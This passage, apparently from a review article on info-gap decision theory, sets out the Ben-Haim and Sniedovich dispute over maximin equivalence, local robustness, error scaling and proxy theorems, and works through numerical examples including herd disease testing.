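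A 2010 study by Zacksenhouse, Bogacz and Holmes, summarized in the Technion's *Behavioral Economics*, tested this more directly. It examined tasks in which people repeatedly choose between two answers and must balance speed against accuracy to earn the most. Only about 30% of people achieved the best balance. The researchers tried to explain the other 70% by assuming that these people were unsure about the task's timing. Under that assumption, a model based on Wald's maximin rule fitted the data well and was a likelier explanation than robust satisficing. When the researchers instead assumed uncertainty about how clear the signal was, neither model fitted adequately.

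### Is the reversal inconsistent?

Psychologists use the term "preference reversal" for a different effect. Many people choose a likely small win over an unlikely large one, but ask a higher price when selling the chance at the large one. Their needs stay the same, and only the form of the question changes. Ben-Haim borrowed the term because he sees a close similarity in structure, but a robust satisficer's ranking changes because the requirement changes.

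For any fixed requirement, the ranking is consistent. Each option has one robustness score, so if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, A must score higher than C. Nobody can therefore charge the decision maker for a series of trades that leads back to the option they started with. Someone whose ceiling kept moving between 120 and 150 might pay repeatedly to swap A and B, but the same can happen to anyone whose needs keep changing.

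Expected utility theory allows the same reversal. Suppose the costs of A and B followed bell curves with standard deviations of 30 and 10. A person who cared only about staying within the ceiling would choose the option more likely to do so, and would also switch from A to B at 130. A new ceiling changes how much that person values each possible cost, so the ranking of A and B can change too.

A more serious difficulty is that the requirement divides results sharply into successes and failures. With a ceiling of 130, a cost of 129 is a success and a cost of 131 is a failure. This makes sense if the buyer would go bankrupt above 130, but if 130 is just a round number, the choice may depend on it for no good reason. Near the crossing, the two options have similar robustness (1.07 for A and 1.2 for B at a ceiling of 132), but their estimated costs still differ by 20.

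### Choosing without a firm requirement

A decision maker who is unsure of the requirement can start by finding where the curves cross. If the ceiling is between 140 and 160, B is more robust throughout the range, so the decision maker doesn't need an exact figure. If it could be anywhere from 110 to 150, the decision maker has to consider how much robustness would be enough.

A's robustness is less than one at every ceiling where it is more robust than B. If errors of two units seem credible, the decision maker would need a ceiling of 140 to be safe with B, or 160 with A. Someone who can raise the money should therefore choose B. Comparing worst results at a chosen level of error is Wald's min-max rule. If the budget cannot go above 120, A is still the more robust option, but the decision maker should prepare for it to go over budget.

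Ben-Haim and colleagues also let decision makers revise the requirement after seeing the curves. A policy maker might at first reject any loss from the moth above $0.2 billion, then find that no available policy comes close to meeting that limit and accept a larger loss. This is sensible because people often do not know what is achievable until they have looked at the options.

However, it also lets someone who already favours an option choose a ceiling that makes that option win. A supporter of A could propose 125, and a supporter of B 135. A ceiling is more credible if its justification does not depend on the options, such as the money in the budget. Revising the requirement can also make the ranking of two options depend on a third. Suppose a decision maker with a ceiling of 140 prefers B, then hears of a cheaper option C and lowers the ceiling to 120. If C becomes unavailable and the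 ceiling stays at 120, the decision maker will choose A.

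## Is info-gap theory a form of worst-case maximization?

Calculating robustness requires finding the worst loss at each horizon of uncertainty. Wald's maximin rule also depends on worst losses, so the info-gap rule may seem to be the same. In the 2006 edition of his book, Ben-Haim called info-gap theory "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". Sniedovich (2007) answered in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* with a proof that the info-gap rule is a special case of Wald's maximin. Ben-Haim accepts that the two are closely related but denies that they are the same strategy. Much of the disagreement arises because the two men apply Wald's rule to different payoffs.

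### The maximin theorem

Wald's rule can be pictured as a game against Nature. The decision maker moves first and picks a decision d. Nature sees the choice and picks the state s that makes the payoff f(d, s) as low as possible. The decision maker therefore looks for the decision with the highest guaranteed payoff:

max over d of ( min of f(d, s) over all s in S(d) )

S(d) is the set of states open to Nature, which may depend on the decision.

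To turn this into the info-gap rule, let the decision maker choose both an option r and a horizon h. Nature then picks any value q in Q(h), and the payoff is

- h, if G(r, q) ≤ Gc
- −∞, if G(r, q) > Gc

In effect, the decision maker claims that option r will meet the requirement everywhere in Q(h), and scores h if Nature cannot choose a point in Q(h) where r fails.

If every value in Q(h) gives an acceptable loss, the payoff is h whatever Nature does. If any value gives an unacceptable loss, Nature picks it and the payoff is −∞. For a given option r, the best h is therefore the largest one at which the worst loss over Q(h) is still within Gc, which is the definition of the robustness ĥ(r, Gc). If the decision maker also chooses r, the best choice is the option with the greatest robustness.

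Some possible bets in the running example, with a cost ceiling of 125, are:

| Bet | Worst cost | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A, h = 0.5 | 115 | 0.5 |
| A, h = 0.83 | 125 | 0.83 |
| A, h = 1 | 130 | −∞ |
| B, h = 0.5 | 125 | 0.5 |
| B, h = 0.83 | 128 | −∞ |

The best bet is A at 0.83, which is also the info-gap answer. This version of the payoff comes from Sniedovich (2008), *Anatomy of a Misguided Maximin/Minimax Formulation of Info-Gap's Robustness Model*. His 2007 proof assigned failure a payoff of zero, which gives the same answer whenever some option meets the requirement at a horizon above zero. If the ceiling were 90, which neither option is expected to meet, the 2007 version would score both options zero, as Ben-Haim's definition does.

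Ben-Haim had argued since 1999 that an info-gap model has no worst case, because a larger horizon always allows something worse. Sniedovich replies in *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* that "worst" refers to whether the requirement is met, not to the size of the loss. Either every value in the set meets the requirement or some value breaks it, and nothing is worse than breaking it. With this payoff, costs of 126 and 1,000 count as the same failure, so the lack of a limit on h does not affect the proof.

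The theorem is correct, but many rules fit the maximin format. Outcome optimization fits it if Nature's set contains only the nominal estimate, and so does maximizing expected utility if the payoff is the expected utility and there is only one state. Fitting the format therefore doesn't show that a rule leads to the same decisions as Wald's rule applied to costs. The info-gap rule has more in common with Wald's than these two rules do, because Nature has a real choice within Q(h).

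### Robustness as a stability radius

Sniedovich (2010), in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory*, adds that info-gap robustness is equivalent to the stability radius, a measure that mathematicians and engineers already used. Sniedovich's *The Mobile Radius of Stability Theorem* dates the stability radius to about 1960. It is the size of the largest ball around a nominal point such that every point in the ball satisfies a stated stability condition.

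For example, suppose a disturbance dies away if a certain coefficient is positive and grows if it is negative. If the nominal value of the coefficient is 3, the stability radius is 3, because any smaller error leaves the system stable. For systems with many coefficients, control engineers look for the smallest combination of errors that would make the system unstable.

In symbols, with B(ρ, p̃) as the ball of radius ρ around the nominal point p̃, the stability radius is

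max { ρ : every p in B(ρ, p̃) is stable }

Sniedovich's *Debunking Info-Gap decision theory* derives info-gap robustness from this by replacing the nominal point with the estimate q̃, the ball with Q(h), and "stable" with "G(r, q) ≤ Gc". In the running example, A is "stable" as long as it costs no more than 125. That limit is 25 above the estimate, or 0.83 in units of A's error scale.

The substitution is exact if the info-gap sets are balls in the usual sense, meaning all the points within some distance of the centre. Interval, envelope, ellipsoid and energy models all have sets of this form, given a suitable measure of distance. A model that let a cost rise by 30h but fall by only 10h would not have them, because distance would depend on direction. Sniedovich covers such cases by treating any info-gap neighbourhood of the estimate as a ball, which slightly extends the usual definition.

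Engineers mostly use the stability radius to study small disturbances around a known operating point. Sniedovich concludes that info-gap analysis is too local for severe uncertainty, but that objection depends on how wrong the estimate may be, which can't be determined from the equivalence between info-gap robustness and the stability radius.

### Ben-Haim's reply

Ben-Haim (2010) argues that robust satisficing and min-max are not identical because they sometimes lead to different decisions. By min-max he means Wald's rule applied to the losses themselves at a fixed horizon.

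Ben-Haim grants that an observer can always describe one strategy as the other, which he calls the "modeller's equivalence". For example, a robust satisficer with a ceiling of 125 chooses A. An economist could explain this choice as that of a min-maxer who expects errors of up to 0.83 units, or any other figure below one, because A's worst cost is lower than B's at all those horizons. Similarly, the economist could describe a min-maxer who expects errors of up to two units, and so chooses B, as a robust satisficer with any ceiling above 130.

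Decision makers do not have this freedom. Someone who thinks the error may reach two units should not start believing in a limit of 0.83 just because it would make A's worst cost acceptable. Ben-Haim calls the resulting choice between the two strategies the "decision maker's preference". With a horizon of two and a ceiling of 125, the min-maxer compares worst costs of 160 for A and 140 for B, and chooses B. The robust satisficer compares robustness of 0.83 for A and 0.5 for B, and chooses A.

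The robustness curves cross at an error of one unit and a cost of 130. The strategies agree when the horizon and the ceiling are both below these respective values or both above them.

| | Ceiling of 125 | Ceiling of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Error of up to 0.4 | Both choose A | Min-max chooses A, robust satisficing B |
| Error of up to 2 | Min-max chooses B, robust satisficing A | Both choose B |

In Ben-Haim's case, at the bottom left, neither option is sure to stay within the ceiling. He prefers A because it stays within the ceiling over a wider range of errors, and he adds that under certain conditions it is also more likely to succeed. This is a good reason if any cost above 125 would bankrupt the buyer, since the size of the overrun would not matter. But if every extra unit of cost hurts, B has the advantage of exceeding the ceiling by at most 15, while A could exceed it by 35.

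The disagreement at the top right counts more against robust satisficing. If the error cannot exceed 0.4 units, A costs at most 112 and B at least 116. The robust satisficer still chooses B, accepting a higher cost to protect against errors that cannot happen. Ben-Haim can reply that he designed the theory for people who do not know such a limit, but anyone who does know one should use it.

This is why Ben-Haim emphasizes the information each strategy needs. Min-max requires a limit on the error, which people often cannot supply. They may still be able to state the largest loss they would accept, which is the limit robust satisficing requires. For example, a company may know the return at which it breaks even without knowing how far the market could fall.

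Van den End and Ben-Haim (2021), in *Robust Policy in Times of Pandemic*, apply this argument to economic policy during COVID-19, when nobody knew how many waves of infection would come or how long immunity from vaccination would last. They compare robust satisficing with robust control, an economic approach derived from min-max. They judge the inputs to robust control hard to supply reliably, and the inputs to robust satisficing only moderately hard, since a government may be unsure of its own priorities. These ratings are their own judgements, and are plausible for a government with a definite goal, such as keeping viable firms in business, but less so for one that has not decided how many bankruptcies it could accept.

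Sniedovich rejects the comparison because nothing in Wald's model requires the decision maker to fix the horizon h in advance. Ben-Haim treats h as a variable in his own rule, so Sniedovich sees no reason to make it a constant in the maximin version. He likens Ben-Haim's argument to concluding that Australia has no kangaroos after searching downtown Melbourne, since finding one maximin model that differs from info-gap does not show that all of them do.

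That fairly answers the claim that no maximin model can represent the info-gap rule, but it doesn't answer Ben-Haim's point about advice. In Sniedovich's model, the payoff is h, the size of the guarantee, and the decision maker has already built the cost ceiling into it. A buyer who applies Wald's rule to the costs themselves needs a limit on the error instead of a cost ceiling, and may choose the other option.

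### Testing imported herds for disease

In *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, Troffaes and Gosling (2011) compared several methods on one problem and found a more direct link between info-gap and worst-case rules. An inspector must decide how many animals to test in an imported herd of 250. If any test is positive, the inspector has the whole herd destroyed at a cost of 100,000 units. If an infected animal gets through, the cost is 10 million. Testing m animals costs 1,000(m − 1)², so ten tests cost 81,000. The tests detect 99.99% of infected animals and clear 99.9% of healthy ones.

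The main unknown is p, the chance that any one animal is infected. Troffaes and Gosling assume that infections are independent, which they consider the worst case for the inspector. (If one sick animal instantly infected the rest, a single test would be enough.) With perfect tests, the chance that an infected herd gets through would be

(1 − p)^m − (1 − p)^250

This is the chance that all the tested animals are healthy, minus the chance that the whole herd is healthy. The expected loss is roughly this figure times 10 million, plus the cost of testing and destroying herds.

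For the info-gap analysis, they let p lie anywhere between zero and h and set a ceiling on the expected loss. They then found the number of tests that kept the loss under the ceiling for the widest range of p.

They also applied maximality, a rule from the theory of imprecise probabilities, in which analysts work with a set of probability distributions when they cannot justify a single one. An option is maximal if no other option has a lower expected loss under every distribution in the set. Here the set contained every distribution with p between zero and h.

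| Ceiling on expected loss | Tests chosen by info-gap | Highest tolerable p | Maximal numbers of tests at that p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 2 | 0.021% | 1 to 2 |
| 1 million | 4 | 0.043% | 1 to 4 |
| 2 million | 6 | 0.091% | 1 to 6 |
| 3 million | 10 | 0.148% | 1 to 10 |
| 4 million | 13 | 0.216% | 1 to 13 |

The info-gap choice was always the largest of the maximal numbers of tests. Doing no tests was never maximal, but only because, under the cost formula, the first test is free and doing none costs 1,000.

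Finally, Troffaes and Gosling did a Bayesian analysis, which puts a single probability distribution on p and minimizes the expected loss. When the distribution's mean was 0.02%, 0.04%, 0.08% and 0.16%, the best number of tests was 2, 3, 6 and 10 respectively. The last distribution gave an expected loss of about 3 million, and info-gap also recommends ten tests when the ceiling is 3 million. They do not find this surprising, because both analyses started from similarly pessimistic assumptions. In both, the recommendation depended heavily on the inputs.

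The choice also made little difference to the loss in this example. At an infection chance of 0.148%, their formula gives an expected loss of about 3.09 million with no tests and 3 million with ten, because ten tests in a herd of 250 will usually miss a rare infection. They also held the cost of an outbreak fixed, although government experts thought an unknown disease could cost the United Kingdom from £0.5 billion to £6 billion. The study is therefore better evidence about how the methods are related than about how many animals to test.

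### When the two rules must agree

Troffaes and Gosling went on to prove that the agreement in their example was not a coincidence. Their first theorem concerns gamma-minimax, which is Wald's rule applied to expected losses. (For gains it is called gamma-maximin.) For each option, the analyst finds the highest expected loss under any distribution in a set, and then picks the option for which this figure is lowest. Let L*(h) be that lowest figure when the set has horizon h. The theorem is that info-gap and gamma-minimax choose the same options if

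- the info-gap ceiling equals L*(h), and
- L* starts to rise as soon as the horizon passes h.

Under these conditions, no option can meet the ceiling beyond h, so the greatest possible robustness is h. An option reaches it only if its worst expected loss at h is at most L*(h), and the options that meet this condition are the gamma-minimax choices. This equivalence uses the original decisions and losses, whereas Sniedovich's requires a new payoff.

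The theorem also explains the disagreement in Ben-Haim's example. The smaller of the two options' worst-case costs reaches 125 at a horizon of 0.83, where min-max and robust satisficing both choose A. The rules disagree at a horizon of two because the smaller worst-case cost there is 140, while robust satisficing uses a ceiling of 125.

When the conditions fail, each rule can rate two options as equal when the other rule would rank them. Suppose one option's worst loss is always one unit lower than another's, but both jump from below the ceiling to above it at the same horizon. Info-gap gives them equal robustness, while gamma-minimax picks the one with the lower loss. Now suppose two options both have a worst loss of zero at first, but the loss starts to rise at a horizon of one for the first option and two for the second. Gamma-minimax at a horizon of one rates them as equal, while info-gap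 with a ceiling of zero picks the second. Troffaes and Gosling think any reasonable person would probably agree with gamma-minimax in the first case and info-gap in the second.

Their other theorem is that if L* rises steadily between zero and h, every info-gap choice for a ceiling between L*(0) and L*(h) is maximal at h. An analyst can therefore find some maximal options by drawing robustness curves, though not always all of them as in the herd example.

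When the ceiling is above the theorem's limit, the info-gap choice can be the worse option. If errors in the running example cannot exceed 0.4 units, the theorem covers ceilings from 100 to 112, and the info-gap choice is A for all of them. At a ceiling of 150, the info-gap choice is B, which costs more than A for every possible error. A decision maker who knows a limit on the error can avoid this mistake by lowering the ceiling to what the best option can guarantee.

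### The dispute over novelty

Whatever one's view of how people should decide, the info-gap rule is an instance of maximin, and its robustness measure is a stability radius as Sniedovich defines the term. Ben-Haim's claim that the theory was radically different from all others was therefore too strong, at least for the robustness calculation. Sniedovich also complains that the 2001 and 2006 books leave out Wald's maximin and robust optimization, the branch of operations research that designs decisions to withstand a set of possible errors. The omission made it harder for readers to compare info-gap with the methods most similar to it.

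Ben-Haim's later wording is more modest. In a 2010 book on economics, quoted in Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), he calls the theory "related to robust-control and min-max methods" but different from them. In his 2012 essay, however, he dismisses Sniedovich's criticism as tendentious. Sniedovich (2022) reviews a more recent publication on info-gap and still objects that it misjudges the theory's place among methods for deep uncertainty.

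The two do agree that algorithms for maximin problems can often calculate info-gap robustness. An analyst with min-max software can solve the problem at a small horizon, then raise the horizon until the lowest guaranteed loss reaches the ceiling. In the running example, that loss is 115 at a horizon of 0.5 and 130 at a horizon of one, so the analyst would search between them and arrive at A with a robustness of 0.83. Troffaes and Gosling note that researchers have already solved info-gap problems this way, including one about selecting nature reserves. Their first theorem gives the conditions under which the method is sure to work.

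## What happens if the starting estimate is badly wrong?

The analyst calculates robustness by starting at the nominal estimate and working outwards. Sniedovich (2009), in *A Guided Tour of Info-Gap's Robustness Analysis*, describes this as a search in which the analyst begins with a horizon of zero, gradually widens the set of values around the estimate, and stops as soon as the set contains a value at which the option fails. Values beyond that first failure don't affect the score. If the estimate is badly wrong, the true value may lie in the part of the range that the analyst never examined.

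Sniedovich objects to the theory's use of one estimate and its surroundings to represent the whole range of possibilities, not to its use of Wald's maximin rule. He calls the result local robustness, by analogy with a local optimum, which is the best option nearby but may be far worse than the best overall.

### A search that stops at the first failure

Suppose an unknown quantity lies between 0 and 100, and the estimate is 10. Option X gives an acceptable result only if the quantity is from 5 to 15. Option Y gives an acceptable result everywhere except strictly between 13 and 14.

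If the estimate is 10, X is safe from 5 to 15, so its robustness is 5. Y first fails just above 13, so its robustness is 3. A robust satisficer therefore chooses X, even though X succeeds on only 10% of the range and Y succeeds on 99% of it. Other estimates give different robustness scores.

| Estimate | Robustness of X | Robustness of Y | More robust option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 5 | Y |
| 10 | 5 | 3 | X |
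| 12 | 3 | 1 | X |
| 20 | 0 | 6 | Y |
| 50 | 0 | 36 | Y |

X is the more robust option only for estimates between 9 and 14.5.

X does better than Y if the quantity is between 13 and 14, and Y does better than X if it is below 5 or above 15. Everywhere else, both succeed, so choosing X makes sense for someone who thinks the true value is more likely to be between 13 and 14 than outside X's limits. A wild guess could not justify that belief, but an accurate estimate could. For example, if the true value followed a bell curve centred on 10, X would be more likely to succeed than Y as long as the standard deviation was below about 2.7.

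Extending the range does not change the scores. If the quantity could be anything up to a million, X would succeed on almost none of the range and Y on almost all of it, but their scores would still be 5 and 3. Sniedovich proved in 2007 that this holds in general, provided that the range extends at least slightly beyond the largest set on which the best option is safe. The sets are nested, so an option that fails somewhere in one set also fails somewhere in every larger set. He concludes that the theory takes no account of the severity of the uncertainty.

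But the same mathematical fact also lets the method work without a limit on the error. Ben-Haim presents this fact as an advantage, and Sniedovich presents it as a flaw.

The harm from a bad estimate depends on the problem. Suppose the only unknown is a load, and the options are cables that each hold up to a certain weight. The most robust cable is the one that holds over the largest part of the range, whatever the estimated load, unless that load is so heavy that every cable would break. Locality can mislead when options fail in different directions, or when one of them fails only within a narrow band. For instance, a rotating shaft may vibrate dangerously near one speed but run safely below and above it, much like option Y.

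### Is a large robustness still local?

In *Fooled by Local Robustness*, Sniedovich (2012) argues that a stability radius measures robustness only around the estimate, which makes it "utterly unsuitable" when the range of possible values is vast, the estimate is poor and there is no information about which values are more likely. Sniedovich gave applied ecologists the same warning in a companion article.

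Ben-Haim replied in the essay that follows Sniedovich's article in the same issue. He argues that a decision with small robustness justifies confidence only near the analyst's model, while one with large robustness justifies confidence over a wide range of departures from it. Starting from the analyst's model does not make the theory local, he says, since all theories of robustness start there. The analyst must judge whether a particular robustness is large, as risk analysts do with other questions.

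Ben-Haim is right about large scores. With an estimate of 50, Y's robustness of 36 guarantees an acceptable result for any true value from 14 to 86, which is nearly three-quarters of the range. Sniedovich's standard can also be too strict. In an example from his 2007 paper, an investor divides a sum between two assets with estimated values of 16 and 14, and needs a final value of at least 10 per unit invested. The most robust plan puts 60% into the first asset and withstands a combined error of 7.2. Sniedovich calls the region this covers minute compared with the whole range, but the range in his model is an infinite plane, so any finite region would be minute. The plane even includes losses of a million per unit invested. An error of 7.2 is about half of either estimate, which many investors would consider large.

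Ben-Haim's reply helps an analyst decide how far to trust the most robust option, but not what to choose when a small score means that option deserves little trust. With an estimate of 10, an analyst who took Ben-Haim's advice would see that a score of 5 is small in a range of 100, and would have little confidence in X. But X would still rank first, and the analyst couldn't tell from the scores of 5 and 3 that Y succeeds almost everywhere else.

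The Australian ecologist Mark Burgman offered a more practical defence in 2008. He argued that people eventually have to buy the nature reserve or build the fence, and then want to know how wrong the model behind that decision could be without spoiling the result. He also thought Sniedovich's definition of severe uncertainty was too narrow to be useful. Sniedovich (2008), in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*, answers that he took the definition from Ben-Haim's books, in which the estimate may be no more than a wild guess. He adds that ecologists were using the theory to choose between options, whereas Burgman was defending it as a check on a choice already made. Burgman's defence works well for that check, but Ben-Haim designed the theory to do more than check past choices.

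Sniedovich had already argued in 2007 that an analysis around the estimate is unreliable under severe uncertainty, because if the estimate were good enough to make the results reliable, the uncertainty would not be severe. However, many estimates are better than a wild guess even though nobody has trustworthy probabilities for their errors. An engineer may know that a metal shell is close to the shape in the drawings without knowing where its dents are. The objection is much weaker in such cases than when the estimate is little more than a starting point.

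### Where plausibility comes in

To decide whether a robustness score is large, the analyst has to judge how plausible errors of different sizes are. In the earlier choice between two options with a cost ceiling of 125, A had a robustness of 0.83, which is reassuring if errors of more than 0.8 units are rare and alarming if errors of three units are common. The info-gap model contains no information about plausibility, because it orders the possible values only by their distance from the estimate.

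Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013) raise this problem in *Severe uncertainty and info‐gap decision theory*, a review of the theory's use in ecology. They object that analysts make ad hoc judgements of plausibility, although the theory's main premise is that analysts have no basis for them. In their view, any claim about the wisdom of the analysis therefore has no logical foundation. They are also concerned that the results are sensitive to the initial estimate, that the analysis is local, and that the model of the errors involves arbitrary choices.

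Hayes and colleagues also found that ecologists had applied the theory almost exclusively to uncertain parameters. The ecologists typically ignored doubts about the model's structure and about how its parameters depend on one another, though these can be just as severe. An ecologist might, for example, let a species' birth rate vary by 50% but never question the assumption that it is the same in crowded and uncrowded habitats. The calculated robustness would not protect against an error in that assumption.

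Keith Hayes, a scientist at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, had made a similar point about plausibility in a 2011 report for the Australian Centre of Excellence for Risk Analysis. Sniedovich quotes it in *The CSIRO Report (Keith Hayes, 2011)*. Hayes warned that analysts who turn to info-gap theory because they are reluctant to specify a probability distribution may be disappointed to find that they must specify how plausible the possible values are before they can identify a robust strategy.

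Sniedovich also argues that even measuring from the estimate assumes that the true value is more likely to be near it. If 10 were no better a guess than 70, there would be no reason to prefer the option that is safe around 10. Defenders of info-gap theory would probably do best to accept this. People often have reason to believe that small errors are more likely than large ones, even if they cannot say how much more likely. That belief is much weaker than a probability distribution and easier to defend.

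But the recommendation depends on that belief, so the analyst should state and justify it. An analyst who rules out errors above two units entirely has also supplied the limit that Wald's min-max rule needs, and could use that rule instead.

### Comparing errors in different quantities

The ranking also depends on how the analyst scales errors in different quantities against each other. Suppose a farmer can plant one crop that fails if rainfall is more than 60 mm below its estimate, or another that fails if the average temperature is more than 2°C above its estimate. If the analyst counts 20 mm of rain and 1°C as one unit of error each, the first crop has a robustness of 3 and the second has a robustness of 2. If the analyst instead counts 40 mm of rain as one unit, the first crop's robustness falls to 1.5 and the second crop ranks higher.

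Letting every quantity vary by the same fraction of its estimate can also be arbitrary, because the result can depend on the units. If the estimates are 800 mm and 20°C, the first crop can withstand an error of 7.5% and the second an error of 10%. In Fahrenheit, the estimated temperature is 68 degrees and the margin is 3.6 degrees, or 5.3%. The farmer would therefore plant the second crop if the analysis used Celsius, but the first if it used Fahrenheit.

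Survival rates have the same problem as temperature. A fall in an animal's annual survival rate from 90% to 85% is a decrease of about 6%, but it raises the death rate by 50%. An ecologist who allows fractional errors will get very different sets depending on which rate the model uses.

In Sniedovich's investment example, doubling the error scale of the second asset raises the first asset's share from 60% to 86%. Swapping the two estimates instead reduces it to 40%. The scales can therefore matter as much as the estimates, although readers of an analysis are probably more likely to question the estimates.

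### What can an analyst do about it?

One remedy is to repeat the analysis from several starting estimates. Hayes considers two equally credible experts who disagree about the best estimate. In the choice between A and B, for example, a second expert might estimate the cost of A at 115 instead of 100. At a ceiling of 125, A's robustness would then fall to 0.33, below B's 0.5. Hayes says the theory may not identify the best action in such a case. He adds that if the robustness is low where the preference changes, the analysis at least shows that current knowledge is insufficient for a reliable decision.

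Sniedovich objects that when different estimates favour different options, an analyst without likelihoods has no way to choose between them. One possible answer is to score each option by its lowest robustness across the estimates. If one expert says 10 and another says 50, X scores 0 and Y scores 3, so Y wins. This requires only a list of credible estimates, but a single eccentric expert can decide the result. For example, a third expert who said 13.5 would reduce Y's score to 0 as well.

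A change in the recommendation may also matter little. If the investor's estimates were both 20, the most robust plan would be an even split instead of 60% in the first asset. But under the original estimates of 16 and 14, an even split has a robustness of 7.07, compared with 7.21 for the best plan, so the investor loses little by choosing either. Choosing wrongly between X and Y could mean failure instead of success over most of the range, so it is worth checking how much each option loses under the other estimates.

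Sprenger (2012), in *Environmental Risk Analysis*, agrees that info-gap robustness is local and would be inadequate if the starting estimate were badly wrong, but he considers it better than maximizing expected utility with doubtful numbers. Where models with different structures provide different starting estimates, he recommends relying on the conclusions they share. His example is a 2007 finding by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide is very unlikely to cause less than 1.5°C of warming. Such agreement gives some protection against structural errors in any one model, but the models may still share a mistaken assumption.

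The error scales can be calibrated against past mistakes. If earlier forecasts missed the rainfall by 30 mm on average and the temperature by 0.5°C, the farmer has good reason to use those figures as units. The first crop then has a robustness of 2 and the second has 4. This requires a record of similar forecasts, which may not exist for a new disease or technology. Someone who has such a record may prefer to estimate probabilities from it. But a record too short to show how often extreme errors occur can still show the typical size of an error, so calibrated scales can be useful when a full distribution would not be trustworthy. Calibration does not help with X and Y, which depend on the same unknown, because a new scale would divide both scores by the same number.

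Sniedovich's remedy, given in a 2022 review, is to analyze either every possible value or a sample large enough to represent them, which he says a proper analysis needs. Robust Decision Making follows this approach by testing strategies across many combinations of assumptions. The 2009 tutorial defines global robustness as the size of the largest set of values for which an option is acceptable. By this measure, X scores 10 and Y scores 99.

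This solves the problem in the example, but it requires a known range and a way to measure size. Suppose a driver's speed over 100 km could be anything from 10 to 100 km/h, and a plan works if the speed is at least 50 km/h. The plan works on 56% of the range of speeds. The same journeys take between one and ten hours, and the plan works if the journey takes at most two, which is only 11% of the range of times. A percentage of the range is therefore no more objective than an error scale. It also gives an unlikely value as much weight as a likely one, so an option can score well by succeeding in situations that will almost certainly never arise.

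A sample can miss failures too. If an analyst tested X and Y at every whole number from 0 to 100, Y would pass every test, because its only failures lie between 13 and 14. A random sample of 100 values would miss them about 37% of the time. With ten unknowns, testing every combination of ten values each would take ten billion runs of the model. An info-gap analysis, if solved exactly, finds any failure within the horizon it covers, however narrow. An analyst can use both methods, sampling widely to see where each option works and then searching outwards from the estimate for narrow failures nearby.

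## Does greater robustness mean a greater chance of success?

Searching outwards from the estimate shows how large an error an option can withstand, but not how likely a larger error is. Ben-Haim nevertheless argues that in many problems the most robust option is also the one most likely to succeed. If so, a decision maker could pick the option with the best chance of success without knowing any of the probabilities.

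The probability of success of decision r is the probability that the uncertain quantity q takes a value at which the loss is acceptable:

Ps(r) = Prob[ G(r, q) ≤ Gc ]

Robustness has the proxy property for two decisions if the more robust one also has the higher probability of success. This assumes that q has a true probability distribution, though the decision maker does not have to know it. Wald doubted that such a distribution exists in most applications.

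With a cost ceiling of 150, B is more robust than A. If each cost follows a bell curve centred on its estimate, the chances of success depend on how widely the costs really vary.

| | Robustness | Chance of success if standard deviations are 30 for A and 10 for B | Chance of success if both are 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1.67 | 0.952 | 0.994 |
| Option B | 3 | 0.999 | 0.933 |

If the standard deviations match the analyst's error scales, B is more robust and more likely to succeed. If both standard deviations are 20 instead, A is more likely to succeed. The robustness scores are the same in both cases because they depend on the analyst's error scales, not on how much the costs actually vary.

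### Why the rankings can differ

An option's success set contains every value of q at which the option succeeds. The probability of success depends on the whole set, while robustness depends only on how far the info-gap sets can grow before they include a value outside the success set. When the estimate is 10, option X from the earlier example is more robust than option Y, although Y succeeds over far more of the range. If every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely, Y has a much better chance of success.

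In a 2009 entry in his *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, Sniedovich proves that the less robust option can be more likely to succeed whenever it succeeds at some value where the more robust one fails. If the true distribution puts all its weight on such values, the less robust option is certain to succeed and the other is certain to fail. If the more robust option succeeds wherever the other does, no distribution can make it the less likely of the two to succeed. A proxy theorem must therefore either apply only when one option succeeds wherever the other does, or assume something about the distribution.

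Sniedovich was responding to a paper in which Ben-Haim and three colleagues considered how high a patient's blood sugar should be before a doctor diagnoses diabetes. A high threshold misses real cases, and a low one produces false alarms. They suggested that the most robust threshold would also have the best chance of keeping the combined risk acceptably low. Sniedovich objected that they made no assumptions linking robustness to probability, and that they could easily have tested the idea by simulation.

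In a 2011 entry in the *Reviews*, he also quotes a 1994 paper in which Ben-Haim wrote that the robustness radius "has no connotation of likelihood". The proxy theorems do not contradict this, because they add assumptions that are not part of the robustness calculation.

### Coherence

The most general proxy theorem is Proposition 1 of Ben-Haim's 2011 paper, a version of which he published as *Robust satisficing and the probability of survival* (2014). It compares two decisions, r₁ and r₂, at one performance requirement, under these conditions:

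- The loss depends on a single uncertain number q and is monotonic in it, which means that it never changes direction as q increases. It may stay level or jump.
- The info-gap sets are nested.
- Both decisions have positive, finite robustness.
- The end of the info-gap range that gives the worst loss moves continuously, without jumping, as h passes the robustness of each decision.

Under these conditions, Ben-Haim proves that the more robust decision is also the likelier to succeed in exactly those cases where the info-gap model and the distribution of q are what he calls coherent.

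To define coherence, suppose that the loss rises with q, as it does when q is a cost. Let t(r) be the highest value of q at which decision r still succeeds, and let q*(h, r) be the highest value of q in the info-gap set at horizon h. The info-gap model and the distribution are coherent if one of the two decisions, say r₁, satisfies both of these inequalities:

Prob[ q ≤ t(r₁) | r₁ ] > Prob[ q ≤ t(r₂) | r₂ ]

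t(r₁) − q*(h, r₁) > t(r₂) − q*(h, r₂), at h = ĥ(r₁) and at h = ĥ(r₂)

The probability inequality means that q is more likely to stay within its limit under r₁ than under r₂. The info-gap inequality compares safety margins, each of which is the gap between a decision's limit and the worst value in its info-gap set. It means that r₁ has the larger margin at both horizons. (If the loss falls as q rises, the definition uses the lowest values instead of the highest.)

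For A and B, the limit is the cost ceiling of 150. At a horizon of 1.67, the worst cost is 150 for A and 136.7 for B, leaving margins of 0 and 13.3. At a horizon of 3, the worst costs are 190 and 150, leaving margins of −40 and 0. B therefore satisfies the info-gap inequality. If the standard deviations are 30 for A and 10 for B, B also satisfies the probability inequality, so the model and the distribution are coherent. If both standard deviations are 20, A satisfies the probability inequality instead, so the model and the distribution are not coherent.

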